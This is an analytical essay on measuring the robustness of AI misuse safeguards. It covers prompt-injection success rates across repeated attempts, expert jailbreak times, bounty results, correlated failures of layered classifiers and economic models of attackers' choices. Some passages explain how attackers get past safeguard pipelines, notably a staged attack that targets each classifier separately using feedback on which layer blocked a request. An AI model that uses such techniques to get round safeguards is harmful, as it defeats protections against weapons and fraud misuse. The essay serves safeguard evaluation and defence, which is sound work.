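The 63% figure has no direct successor. In the July 2026 system card for Opus 5, Anthropic says it no longer reports the old benchmark because Claude models had been close to the best possible score for several releases. The replacement, also from Gray Swan, has more varied and realistic scenarios, but the published results stop at 15 attempts. In September, Anthropic published results for 1,804 fixed attacks in 37 scenarios. The last column shows the rate we would expect if attempts were independent and each succeeded at the one-attempt rate.

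| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 15 if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

Rounding could explain the whole difference for Fable 5.1, but not for Fable 5. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released later in September, describes the model's prompt injection results as similar to or better than those of Opus 5.

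These rates are very low, but 15 attempts are too few to show where the curves flatten. Someone with 200 attempts could succeed in many more scenarios, or in only a few more if nearly all the weak ones had already been broken.

A July test of Opus 5 shows how much scenarios can differ in difficulty. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer through its screen. With reasoning turned on and no extra safeguards, Shade succeeded in about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%), all in the same scenario. If the scenarios had been equally difficult, Shade would have succeeded at least once in about two thirds of them. An operator who looked only at the 0.54% average would underestimate the success rate in the weak scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts worked, and miss that none worked in the other 13.

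With so few scenarios, chance can also make a safeguard look harmful. In the same kind of test on Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, safeguards cut the success rate for a single attempt from 28.4% to 18.9%. But the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded rose from 85.7% to 92.9%. If there were 14 scenarios, as in the later tests, that increase is a single scenario.

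### Hours of expert work

Attempts are easy to count, but their number is a poor measure of effort because one attempt may take a second and another a week. The UK AI Security Institute therefore measures how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak, which is an attack that gets a model to comply with a large share of harmful requests in some category.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. Both tests used requests about biological misuse, which companies guard against unusually heavily. Experts took about 10 minutes to develop an attack on the earlier model and more than seven hours to develop one on the later model, a roughly 40-fold increase. The two attacks worked about equally well.

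This is encouraging, but the two times measure somewhat different work. The experts broke the earlier model with a publicly known attack, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else had spent inventing it. For the later model, they had to invent an attack themselves. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute's team, calls attack time a "pretty rough metric".

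The comparison also rests on one search per model. If experts have a constant chance of success in each hour, search times follow an exponential distribution. A 40-fold difference between two single searches is then compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true ratio between average times anywhere from about 1 to 1,600. Experienced testers' times probably vary less than that, so the real uncertainty may be smaller, but several teams working separately on each model would give a much better estimate.

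The effort needed to jailbreak a model also depends on the type of request. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. A company that advertises the five-hour figure may be accurate about biology even if its model is easy to misuse for fraud. The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, though it expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the one that took them seven hours.

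### The Constitutional Classifiers bounties

Anthropic has run much longer tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, which monitor conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains the classifiers on synthetic examples based on written rules about what Claude may discuss. In its account of the second generation, Anthropic reports that the first generation cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test.

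Anthropic first invited people to attack a prototype in 2024 and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none found one. The prototype refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a more permissive version and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025. This time 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four passed all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total.

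That comes to about $15 per hour, but this figure doesn't measure what an attack would cost. Most participants earned nothing, and many probably took part for fun or prestige. Hiring the same people to commit a crime might cost far more, though a criminal who already knew the winning technique wouldn't need to hire anyone. Hours without a reported success may also overstate the difficulty if people find attacks and don't report them.

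For the second generation, Anthropic counted more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. The testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. This sounds like a clear improvement on the public challenge, but the hours alone can't show it. If people find a universal jailbreak once every 3,700 hours on average, the chance of finding none in 1,700 hours is

e^(−1,700 ÷ 3,700) ≈ 63%

A system no harder to break than the old one would therefore produce the same result more than half the time. A direct comparison is better evidence. Human attackers succeeded less than half as often against a new classifier that reads each answer together with the question as they did against the old design.

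Jailbreaks can also make the model's answers worse. With some jailbreaks, the model's score on a graduate-level science test fell from 74% to as low as 32%. An attacker who gets past the classifier this way may receive instructions that don't work. Other jailbreaks lowered the score less, and Anthropic expects attackers to find new ones that preserve more of the model's ability. A measure of effort per success should therefore count only answers that are good enough to use.

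### Forecasting from a few attempts to many

Before release, testers can make only thousands of attempts, but a popular model may receive billions of requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to extrapolate from test results to behavior at that scale.

They estimate how likely the model is to give a harmful reply to each test query. A query that produces one only once in 10,000 replies would nearly always look safe if testers sampled a single reply. The researchers then look at the most dangerous queries in the test. As the number of queries n grows, the highest probability among them, p, tends to follow

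−log p ≈ C × n^(−d)

where C and d are constants fitted to the worst queries observed so far.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the worst of 100 queries has a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful reply and the worst of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. If p is that chance, −log p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, which is 0.75 times its earlier value. If every further tenfold increase in the number of queries also multiplies −log p by 0.75, the worst of 100,000 queries will have about a 2% chance.

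Jones and colleagues used this method to forecast behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis, for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Individual forecasts can still be quite wrong, because small errors in the fitted line grow as it is extended. In the example, a factor of 0.70 instead of 0.75 would give a forecast of 3.4%, and a factor of 0.80 would give 1.2%.

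A bigger problem for safeguard testing is that the method assumes future queries will resemble the test queries. This may be reasonable for ordinary users who get a dangerous reply by accident. But attackers deliberately search for weaknesses and copy each other's techniques, so the Lucas critique applies to these forecasts too.

Extrapolation can go wrong even when the attacks haven't changed, as the Opus 4.5 figures show. Suppose a tester had seen only the rates for one and ten attempts, and assumed that difficulty varies smoothly between goals, following a beta distribution (a common choice for probabilities that differ from case to case). The fitted curve would predict a rate of about 85% after a hundred attempts. This is closer to the measured 63% than the 99.2% predicted by assuming independent attempts, but still 22 percentage points too high.

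### Attacks get cheaper

Estimates of effort stay accurate when attackers switch between known techniques, but they can quickly become outdated when attackers learn. The experts' jailbreak took only 10 minutes because someone had already published the method. If somebody posted the seven-hour jailbreak online, the next attacker might also need only minutes. Automation can also replace expert time, and in February 2026 the institute published an automated method for attacking well-defended models.

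Gray Swan's work on Shade shows how much a better attacker can change the results. In September 2026, Anthropic reported tests of the existing version of Shade and a stronger one that Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Both made 200 attempts at each of the same 40 coding scenarios. The table shows results with reasoning on and without the classifiers that look for injected instructions.

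| Model | Earlier attacker, attempts | Earlier attacker, scenarios | Stronger attacker, attempts | Stronger attacker, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

The expected number of attempts per success against Opus 5 fell from about 37 with the earlier attacker to just over one with the stronger attacker. Opus 5 looked more robust than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but much less robust against the stronger one. Anthropic's other classifiers passed many of these requests to an older model, so the rates describe the system users would encounter, not only the model named in each row.

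Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test and doesn't expect real attackers to do this well. Gray Swan trained it on the same 40 scenarios it later attacked, whereas real attackers usually don't know their target's exact setup and risk detection when they try repeatedly. These differences are a good reason to doubt that a criminal could succeed 91% of the time, but a weaker reason to trust the earlier attacker's 2.68%, because Gray Swan had trained that attacker on these scenarios too.

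Changing the attacker can also make it hard to compare models over time. With extended reasoning, Opus 4.5 resisted every attack in Anthropic's computer-use test, and the company said it would develop stronger attacks. For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reports attack success rates of 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. The newer model may have been weaker, or the attacks may have improved. Anthropic could find out by running the newer attacks against Opus 4.5.

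A model's score can change within months even if the model stays the same. In July, the replacement benchmark showed attack success rates against Opus 5 of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for 15. In September the rates were 0.4% and 4.8%, after Gray Swan had added scenarios and attacks and Anthropic had changed which classifiers were active in the test.

An estimate of the effort an attack takes needs a date, a version of the safeguard and a description of the attackers, including which techniques they already knew. "Seven hours in 2025, for experts who had to invent a new attack" is a useful measurement, but "seven hours" alone could mislead a deployer a year later. Developers can make attacks harder again by blocking a technique once they learn of it. They can't do this for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so attacks on those copies will tend to take less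 effort as knowledge of the techniques spreads.

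## Why tests of single safeguards do not predict a combined system

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual way to calculate how well separately tested safeguards work together. If the layers fail independently, an attack's chance of getting past all of them is the product of its chances of getting past each one. Two layers that each let through 10% of attacks would together let through 1%. Whether this calculation is right matters a good deal because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers increasingly combine safety-trained models with filters on inputs and outputs.

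### The correlation between two layers

Suppose that two layers check the same inputs. Let p1 and p2 be the shares of attacks that get past each layer, and ρ the correlation between their failures. The share that gets past both is exactly

p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))

If ρ is 0, the second term disappears and the usual calculation is correct. If both layers let through 10% and ρ is 0.62, the result is

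0.10 × 0.10 + 0.62 × √(0.09 × 0.09) = 0.01 + 0.0558 ≈ 6.6%

The second layer still helps, but it stops only about a third of the attacks that pass the first, whereas the usual calculation assumes it stops 90%.

Layers can be this strongly correlated just because some attacks are harder to catch than others. Suppose one attack in ten is well disguised and has an 80% chance of getting past each layer, while the rest have about a 2.2% chance. Each layer then misses 10% of attacks overall. Even if the layers fail independently on each kind of attack, 64% of the well-disguised ones get past both, so about 6.4% of all attacks do.

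Software engineers have known about this problem for decades. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem.

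Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often safeguards fail together when they check an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out. The test included 560 actions that a safeguard ought to block. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If the judges had failed independently, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did, a correlation (ρ) of about 0.43. Yang also paired one of these judges with a layer of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the actions, and 1.3% got past both layers, close to the 1.4% expected if the layers failed independently.

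Layers that work differently may therefore combine better than several of the same kind. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found some support for this at Anthropic. A probe, which reads the protected model's internal activity, and a separate classifier made more independent errors than two separate classifiers did. But independence helps little if a layer is weak. Yang's rules missed 53% on a set of actions involving cloud services and similar systems, which they were not designed for. Nobody in that test tried to get past both layers, and someone who had read the rules could word a harmful action to avoid them all.

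A layer's own miss rate is also a poor guide to what it will add. When Yang extended the rules to cover cloud services, the rules alone missed a fifth fewer actions. But when combined with any three of the four judges in the test, the extra rules caught nothing that the judges had missed.

Jailbreak tests also show correlated failures. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested three classifiers that check a model's replies. Used separately, the classifiers reduced the attack success rate per goal by 67%, 71% and 67%. If their failures were independent, all three together would reduce it by roughly 97%, but the measured reduction was 86.7%, which left about four times as many successful attacks as expected. Luo and Han chose the attacks because they had succeeded on unprotected models, so attacks designed to beat these classifiers might have succeeded even more often.

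### Three questions about failing together

In Yang's test, every layer saw the same inputs. An adaptive attacker writes new attacks for each target, so it becomes less clear what it means for two layers to fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, separate three estimands:

- whether an attacker can achieve the same harmful goals past each layer, using a different attack for each
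- whether two layers fail on the same input, which is what the formula describes
- what an attacker achieves against the assembled system

The failure rates of two safeguards tested separately don't determine the failure rate of the two combined. Suppose one layer blocks garbled text and another blocks openly harmful requests. An attacker with 100 goals gets past the first by asking plainly and past the second by garbling the request. Each layer fails on all 100 goals when tested alone, but none of these attacks gets past both. Against the combined system, the attacker might find a fluent, innocent-looking way to ask for all 100, or might find nothing that works.

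In theory, if the layers only block inputs, any attack that passes the whole system also passes each layer, so a perfect attacker can't achieve more goals against the system than against any single layer. Real tests don't guarantee this result because finding an attack is partly luck, and a search may fail against one layer but succeed against the whole system. Some safeguards also rewrite the input or add instructions for the model, which changes what later layers have to judge, so the limit may not apply to them.

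### Seven safeguards on two models

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities using seven safeguards and two open-weight models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b. The safeguards were:

- a filter for text that the model finds improbable
- a check for unusual strings of text
- a guard classifier
- two probes
- an instruction that encourages the model to refuse
- a method that alters several copies of each prompt and takes a majority vote on the replies

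The main attack put each of 100 harmful requests into different combinations of stock sentences and kept the combinations that worked best against the safeguard in place. The researchers ran every search three times.

Without any safeguard, the attack achieved 74% of the goals on Vicuna, though not exactly the same goals each time. The correlation between two runs averaged 0.620. This reflects the attack and the goals, some of which are easier than others. The attack's results against two safeguards would need to correlate more strongly than this to show that the safeguards share a particular weakness.

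No pair of safeguards was clearly more correlated than pairs of unprotected runs. Among the 15 pairs without the guard classifier, correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Five were above 0.620, by at most 0.026, which is small compared with the spread between the three pairs of unprotected runs (0.564 to 0.658). The six pairs with the guard classifier had correlations close to zero because it blocked nearly everything. The other safeguards were far from independent, but mostly because they shared the same easy and hard goals. Adjusting for how often each goal succeeded without a safeguard removed 71% of the average correlation among the 15 pairs.

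The attacker wrote separate prompts for each safeguard, so these correlations measure whether safeguards tend to fail on the same goals. The earlier calculation with 0.62 therefore shows how much a correlation of that size would matter, but doesn't estimate how often two of these safeguards fail on the same input.

To measure failures on the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed sent 800 finished attack prompts to every safeguard. The filter for improbable text and one of the probes had a correlation of exactly 1, but only because neither blocked any prompts and both passed on the unprotected model's replies. Testers can spot this by including the unprotected model in the comparison.

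The same filter blocked every prompt in a different attack that added a string of unnatural text. How well a safeguard works can depend heavily on the attack, as it did for the guard classifier. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran a second attack in which a language model read each reply and rewrote its request, using about a thirtieth as many attempts. The table gives the share of goals achieved on Vicuna.

| Safeguard | Recombined sentences | Rewriting by a language model |
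|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Instruction to refuse | 75% | 7% |
| Majority vote | 65% | 19% |
| Guard classifier | 3% | 19% |

The guard classifier looks excellent against the first attack and almost useless against the second. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of attacks of the second kind failed against the classifier, but 78% failed with no safeguard at all. The instruction to refuse shows the opposite pattern. A company that ran only the first attack would probably keep the classifier and drop the instruction, even though the instruction worked better against the second attack.

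The researchers then used the first attack on assembled systems. It achieved 2.3% of the goals against all seven safeguards together, compared with 3.0% against the guard classifier alone. Against the other six together, it achieved 57.3%. Counting only the goals that the attacker had achieved against every one of the six separately would have predicted 47.3%. Multiplying the six success rates would have predicted about 14%, which is too low partly because each rate already includes the model's own refusals, so the multiplication counts them six times.

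Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between 47.3% and 57.3% to interactions between the safeguards. Luck in the search may explain much of it, though. If two runs each achieve 74% of the goals and their correlation is 0.62, the share achieved in both is

0.74 × 0.74 + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 67%

Counting only goals achieved in both runs would therefore underestimate the attacker's success rate by about seven points even with no safeguards. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked four pairs of safeguards as assembled systems, this kind of prediction was seven to nine points too low, which made the systems look safer than they were, whatever the cause of the error.

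The evidence for interactions is much stronger for false refusals. When the researchers tested the seven safeguards separately on 100 harmless requests, 60 were refused by at least one. The combined system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own. Adding the other six safeguards to the guard classifier more than tripled false refusals, from 26 to 83, while reducing the first attack's success rate by less than one percentage point.

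None of these rates should be applied to a current system, because both models date from 2023 and are tiny by today's standards, and the attacks were single-message jailbreaks. The results were already less informative for the second model, Llama-2, which refuses more readily. Without safeguards, the attack achieved only about 15% of the goals. Correlations between runs ranged from 0.171 to 0.504, which is too wide a range to compare with the correlations between safeguards. The full seven-layer system stopped all 300 attempts, but it also refused every harmless request. Correlations are hard to estimate when attacks rarely succeed, so this method is least useful for strong safeguards. The distinction between the three estimands applies to newer systems too, because it doesn't depend on the models.

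### An attack on a whole pipeline

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-14B, with one classifier checking inputs and another checking replies, on requests for help with causing severe harm. The best ordinary attack succeeded on none of the requests against their strongest pipeline. They then developed a staged attack that targeted each component separately and combined the results, and it succeeded on 71% of the requests against the same pipeline.

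The staged attack used information about which component had blocked each attempt. Suppose, with invented figures, that one attempt in 100 gets past each of two layers, independently. Getting past both at once takes 10,000 attempts on average. An attacker who can see which layer blocked an attempt could instead find a way past the first in about 100 attempts and the second in about 100 more, provided that the two methods work together. Multiplying the layers' rates gives the correct success rate for a single blind attempt but overestimates this attacker's effort by a factor of 50.

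McKenzie and colleagues recommend hiding which layer blocked a request, which would make this harder. That may not be enough, because an attack they developed on a substitute pipeline they controlled achieved 33% of the goals against the real target.

The pipeline provided some protection, since the staged attack achieved less than the ordinary attack did on the unprotected model. The researchers also gave the defense an advantage by setting the classifiers to refuse 15% of harmless requests, far more than most products could tolerate. However, the classifiers were small open-weight models and checked only completed replies. The attack developed on the substitute pipeline would not have worked against a classifier that checks each reply as the model writes it. McKenzie and colleagues found weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking components separately, so the general approach was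 not limited to small models.

Some weaknesses arise only from how safeguards are combined. Anthropic's earlier Constitutional Classifiers checked questions and answers separately, and attackers found ways to make each look harmless on its own. A test of either classifier alone could easily have missed this weakness. The newer design reads both together and had a lower rate of successful attacks, but the improvement is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues counted only 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old design and two in 226,000 on the new one. If the designs were equally weak, a result at least this favourable to the new one would still occur about a quarter of the time.

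### What to test together

Testers should attack the system that users will encounter, with the same model, layers, thresholds and refusal messages. The layers should also be in the same order, because a safeguard that rewrites prompts affects everything after it. Testers should use several kinds of attack and measure false refusals on the same assembled system.

Testing every combination of layers soon becomes impractical, since seven layers can form 127 different systems. To learn what each layer contributes, testers can attack the full system and then attack it again with each layer removed in turn, which takes eight tests for seven layers. The attacker has to search for new attacks each time, because replaying attacks developed against the full system would miss those that the removed layer used to stop. Tests of single layers are still an easy way to find layers that do nothing, if testers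 compare the results with those for the unprotected model.

If a layer refers difficult cases to people, those people are part of the system. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions for human review. If reviewers stop all 47, the judge's miss rate is 1.4%. If they all go ahead without review, it is 9.8%.

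## Estimating attackers' costs and aims to predict their response

Even a test of the complete system can't show how many attackers will switch to another model or give up. Economists predict such choices with structural models, their standard answer to the Lucas critique. They estimate what people want and what each option costs them, then calculate what people would do under a new policy. This works only if the policy doesn't change the estimated quantities.

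### Paying people to fool an algorithm

The economists Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight tried this approach on people with a reason to deceive an algorithm. Some lenders in Kenya decide who gets a small loan based on how applicants use their phones, and borrowers learn which habits raise their borrowing limit. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rules and took $30,000 in a day.

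*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* models a person who receives β for each unit of some behaviour x, such as a phone call. Without the reward, the person would do x0 of it. Changing the behaviour takes effort, and the cost of that effort grows with the square of the change:

payoff = β × x − ½ × c × (x − x0)²

A large c means that the behaviour is hard to change. Each extra call takes more effort than the one before, so people add calls until the effort of one more equals the reward for it. That happens at

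x = x0 + β ÷ c

With several behaviours, c becomes a matrix C, which can also describe cases where changing one behaviour makes another easier to change. The formula is then x = x0 + C⁻¹β. The experiment's data were too noisy to measure most of these links, so the researchers set them to zero.

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) revises the earlier analysis. One rule in the paper, meant to reward people with high incomes, pays 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and deducts 0.395 cents for each outgoing text. The estimated values of c are 0.480 for calls and 0.035 for texts. For someone of baseline ability, the model predicts 0.625 ÷ 0.480 ≈ 1.3 more calls a week and 0.395 ÷ 0.035 ≈ 11 fewer texts. Texts are a poor basis for the rule because people can easily change how many they send.

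Gaming makes the rule less accurate because people differ in how easily they change their behaviour. Someone who sends few texts may have a high income or may just be good at gaming the rule. If everyone sent 11 fewer texts, the designer could add a constant to the rule and lose no accuracy. In the revised estimates, a person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could change their behaviour about twice as easily as someone at the 10th.

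The robust method takes this into account when it chooses the rule. If y is the payment a person ought to get, it picks the constant α and the weights β that minimize the average of

[y − α − β × (x0 + β ÷ c)]²

Ordinary regression leaves out β ÷ c and so assumes behaviour will stay at x0. The robust version includes this term, so a larger weight on texts also increases the predicted change in texts. The method therefore shifts weight towards behaviours that are harder to change, even if they predicted income slightly less well in the original data.

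Companies often retrain a rule after people have adapted to it, but this can fail badly. In one simulation, which the researchers chose to show how much damage manipulation can do, a standard rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded. Retraining on the new behaviour cut the error to about 1,500, but it returned to 4,200 in the next round. After a thousand rounds it was still above 1,000, while the robust rule's error was about 7. In simulations based on the researchers' real data, retraining nearly matched the robust rule after about four rounds, then got worse.

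### The experiment in Kenya

To estimate c, the researchers recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. In some weeks, participants received the same payment whatever they did, which gave an estimate of x0. In others, the app offered a reward for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers chose the behaviour and the amount at random, so any average difference from the fixed-payment weeks could be attributed to the reward. The number of texts sent responded about 49 times as strongly to rewards as the number of people called during working hours.

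The app then offered up to 1,000 shillings if it predicted that the participant had a high income, for example, or scored well on an intelligence test. Some participants saw only the target, while others also saw the exact formula and a calculator that showed the payment for any pattern of phone use.

Accuracy here means how close the payments came to what people would have received if the app had known their true characteristics. Under standard rules that participants couldn't see, the typical error was $3.78. Revealing the rules raised it by 23%, to $4.64. With robust rules that participants could see, the error was $4.13, 9.3% more than with the hidden standard rules. In the 2020 version of the study, which pooled fewer characteristics, the two increases were 23% and about 8%.

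The advantage of the robust rules was statistically significant when the researchers pooled all characteristics, but not for income alone. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so even the hidden rules were not very accurate.

The model predicted an error of $4.02 for visible robust rules, close to the actual $4.13, but $7.78 for visible standard rules, far above the actual $4.64. It ranked the two kinds of rule correctly but greatly overestimated how much damage manipulation would do to the standard one. A company that used a similar model to choose between safeguards might choose the right one and still be badly wrong about how much harm would get through.

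People who saw only the target often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. Across all the rules, 38.5% of their estimated changes were in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% for people who saw the formula. Someone who knows what a classifier is for, but not how it works, may be just as confused at first. But a jailbreaker sees a refusal within seconds and can try again, while these participants waited until the end of the week for their payment.

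The researchers also checked whether costs were quadratic. If so, doubling the payment should double the change in behaviour. According to the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), this was roughly true for rewards, but people seemed to respond less to penalties. Few participants faced penalties, so that result is uncertain.

### An attacker's choice

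Quadratic costs suit phone calls better than attacks, because a person can always make one more call, while an attack usually either works or fails and an attacker who keeps failing may leave. A model of misuse therefore needs to represent a choice between separate options, such as trying again or leaving.

Let V be what success is worth to an attacker in money, k the cost of an attempt, and p its chance of success. If attempts are independent and the attacker continues until one succeeds, the expected cost is k ÷ p. The attacker could instead use an open-weight model, which gives a result worth a share g of V and costs m. The payoffs are

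stay = V − k ÷ p

move = g × V − m

quit = 0

As an invented example, suppose an attempt costs $2 and a new safeguard cuts its chance of success from 10% to 0.5%. The expected cost of a success rises from $20 to $400. The open-weight model gives 40% of V for $50.

| Value of success, V | Stay | Move | Quit | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | −$300 | −$10 | $0 | Quit |
| $400 | $0 | $110 | $0 | Move |
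| $1,000 | $600 | $350 | $0 | Stay |
| $10,000 | $9,600 | $3,950 | $0 | Stay |

Under the old safeguard, all four would have stayed. Under the new one, moving is better than quitting when V is above $125, and staying is better than moving when V is above

(k ÷ p − m) ÷ (1 − g) = (400 − 50) ÷ 0.6 ≈ $583

The same formula works for a safeguard that nobody has deployed yet. If the chance of success were 0.25%, the expected cost would be $800 and the threshold $1,250, so the $1,000 attacker would move too.

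Suppose there are 1,000 attackers with V = $100, 200 with $400, 50 with $1,000 and 5 with $10,000, and each wants one success. The new safeguard cuts the number who stay from 1,255 to 55, so successes on this system fall by 96%. But each success now takes 200 attempts on average instead of 10, so total attempts fall by only 12%, from 12,550 to 11,000. A company that judged the safeguard by the number of attempts in its logs would think it had barely worked.

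The attackers who stay are also the ones with the most to gain. If harm is proportional to V, the 55 remaining successes do 36% as much harm as the original 1,255. Another 200 attackers cause some harm with the open-weight model, which brings the total to 47%. But harm may not be proportional to V. A thief may gain $1,000 from an attack that costs a hospital millions, and a terrorist's aims are hard to value in money.

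The outcome also depends on products that the company doesn't control. If open-weight models improve until they give 80% of V for the same $50, the attackers with V = $100, $400 and $1,000 all switch to them. The same safeguard now displaces attackers it used to deter. A forecast made before that improvement would be wrong even if every estimate of V was correct.

Attackers also need time to learn that p has fallen. Suppose that each of the 1,000 people with V = $100 still expects a 10% success rate and tries 30 times before giving up. Each spends up to $60 and has a 14% chance of success along the way:

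1 − 0.995^30 ≈ 14%

Together they achieve about 140 successes, more than twice as many as the 55 people who stay. The model correctly predicts that they will quit, but they do most of their harm before then. A forecast for the first month therefore needs an estimate of what attackers believe as well as what they want.

The formula k ÷ p also assumes that attempts are independent, but Gray Swan's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 suggest they are not, since the success rate fell to about 0.65% per attempt after ten failed attempts at a goal. At $2 an attempt, an attacker with no alternative should stop at that point unless V is above about $308. Testers can replace k ÷ p with the measured curve of success against attempts and find the point where another attempt no longer pays.

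Real people won't all pick the option with the highest payoff, either. Economists usually allow for this by making better options more likely instead of certain. In the common logit model, the share of people who choose an option is proportional to

e^(payoff ÷ s)

where a larger s means less predictable choices. With s = $100, 60% of attackers with V = $400 would move, 20% would stay and 20% would quit. This small spread matters when there are many attackers, because some will persist even though it doesn't pay.

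### What data could reveal V

A developer can measure k and p before release by having adaptive attackers test the new safeguard and recording their effort. V, g and m are harder to measure because only real attackers' choices reveal them. Under the old safeguard, all 1,255 attackers in the example kept attacking at an expected cost of $20. The company can infer that success was worth at least $20 to each of them, but not whether it was worth $100 or $10,000.

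The company learns more if the cost changes. At $120 per success, 255 attackers would stay, and at $400, 55 would. The company could then estimate how many attackers stay at costs between $20 and $400, but it couldn't tell that the first 1,000 to leave had quit and the next 200 had moved to other systems. It doesn't need to know this to forecast harm on its own system, and Marschak advised estimating only the combination of parameters that a decision requires. A government that cares about harm on every system does need to know how many attackers quit and how many moved.

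The company has no data above $400, so it can't tell whether the last 55 attackers would leave at $1,000 or continue to $10,000. The model is therefore least reliable for the attackers who matter most, the ones a stronger safeguard would have to stop.

The changes in cost also have to be unrelated to changes in the attackers. Companies tend to tighten safeguards when attacks increase, which can hide the effect of tightening. Björkegren and his colleagues avoided this problem by choosing payments at random. An AI company could do something similar for minor misuse, for example by requiring extra identity checks from a random half of suspicious accounts. It could also introduce a stricter classifier for some accounts before others. The release of a strong open-weight model changes g and m at a time the company didn't choose, which could help separate moving from quitting if other companies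 shared their records. Black-market prices for jailbreaks would give a minimum for what some buyers think success is worth.

No responsible company would randomly weaken its safeguards against requests about weapons, so developers will have to rely largely on expert judgement for the most dangerous kinds of misuse. Björkegren and colleagues tested this kind of judgement in the Kenyan study by asking 13 experts and 158 online workers to predict how much people would change various phone habits for money. The respondents greatly underestimated how much easier some behaviours are to change than others. For seven behaviours used in the rules, the costs implied by their answers differed by a factor of about 1.5 at most, while the measured costs differed by a factor of about 100.

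Even so, these guesses were useful for income. In simulations, an income rule based on the survey achieved about four fifths of the improvement of a rule based on measured costs, but a survey-based rule for intelligence achieved no improvement. Most of the respondents were online workers. Specialists in biological weapons or fraud may know their subjects better, but they rarely see how their predictions turn out.

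### A safety case for misuse safeguards

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In AI safety, the closest work to the attacker's choice model is *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). It describes a hypothetical company whose AI assistant could help novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, cause large-scale harm. The relevant burden on these novices is time, and the paper examines whether safeguards add enough of it to make them give up.

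The model needs the following inputs.

| Input | Where the company gets it |
|---|---|
| Number of serious attempts per year | Experts |
| Harm per successful attempt | Experts |
| How long novices are willing to spend | Experts |
| Chance of success after a given time, without the assistant | Experts |
| The same chance with an unprotected assistant | Experts, using tests of the model's abilities |
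| Harmful requests per day to an unprotected assistant, Q | Experts, using the same tests |
| Time needed to get r requests past the safeguards, E(r) | Paid attackers |

To measure E(r), the company records how many answers paid attackers get to a set of harmful requests over time. When attackers would have lost an account, the company tells them but lets them keep using it, because a real ban would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks. It then adds to their recorded time the time that a separate group of testers needed to get a new account.

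If P(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t, and f(t) is the share of people who spend that long, then

expected harm per year = attempts per year × harm per success × Σ f(t) × P(t)

Safeguards enter through the equation

P_protected(r ÷ Q + E(r)) = P_unprotected(r ÷ Q)

In words, someone who has made r requests has made as much progress as they would have without safeguards, but has taken E(r) longer. To find the harm that the release adds, the company then subtracts the harm expected if it didn't release the assistant.

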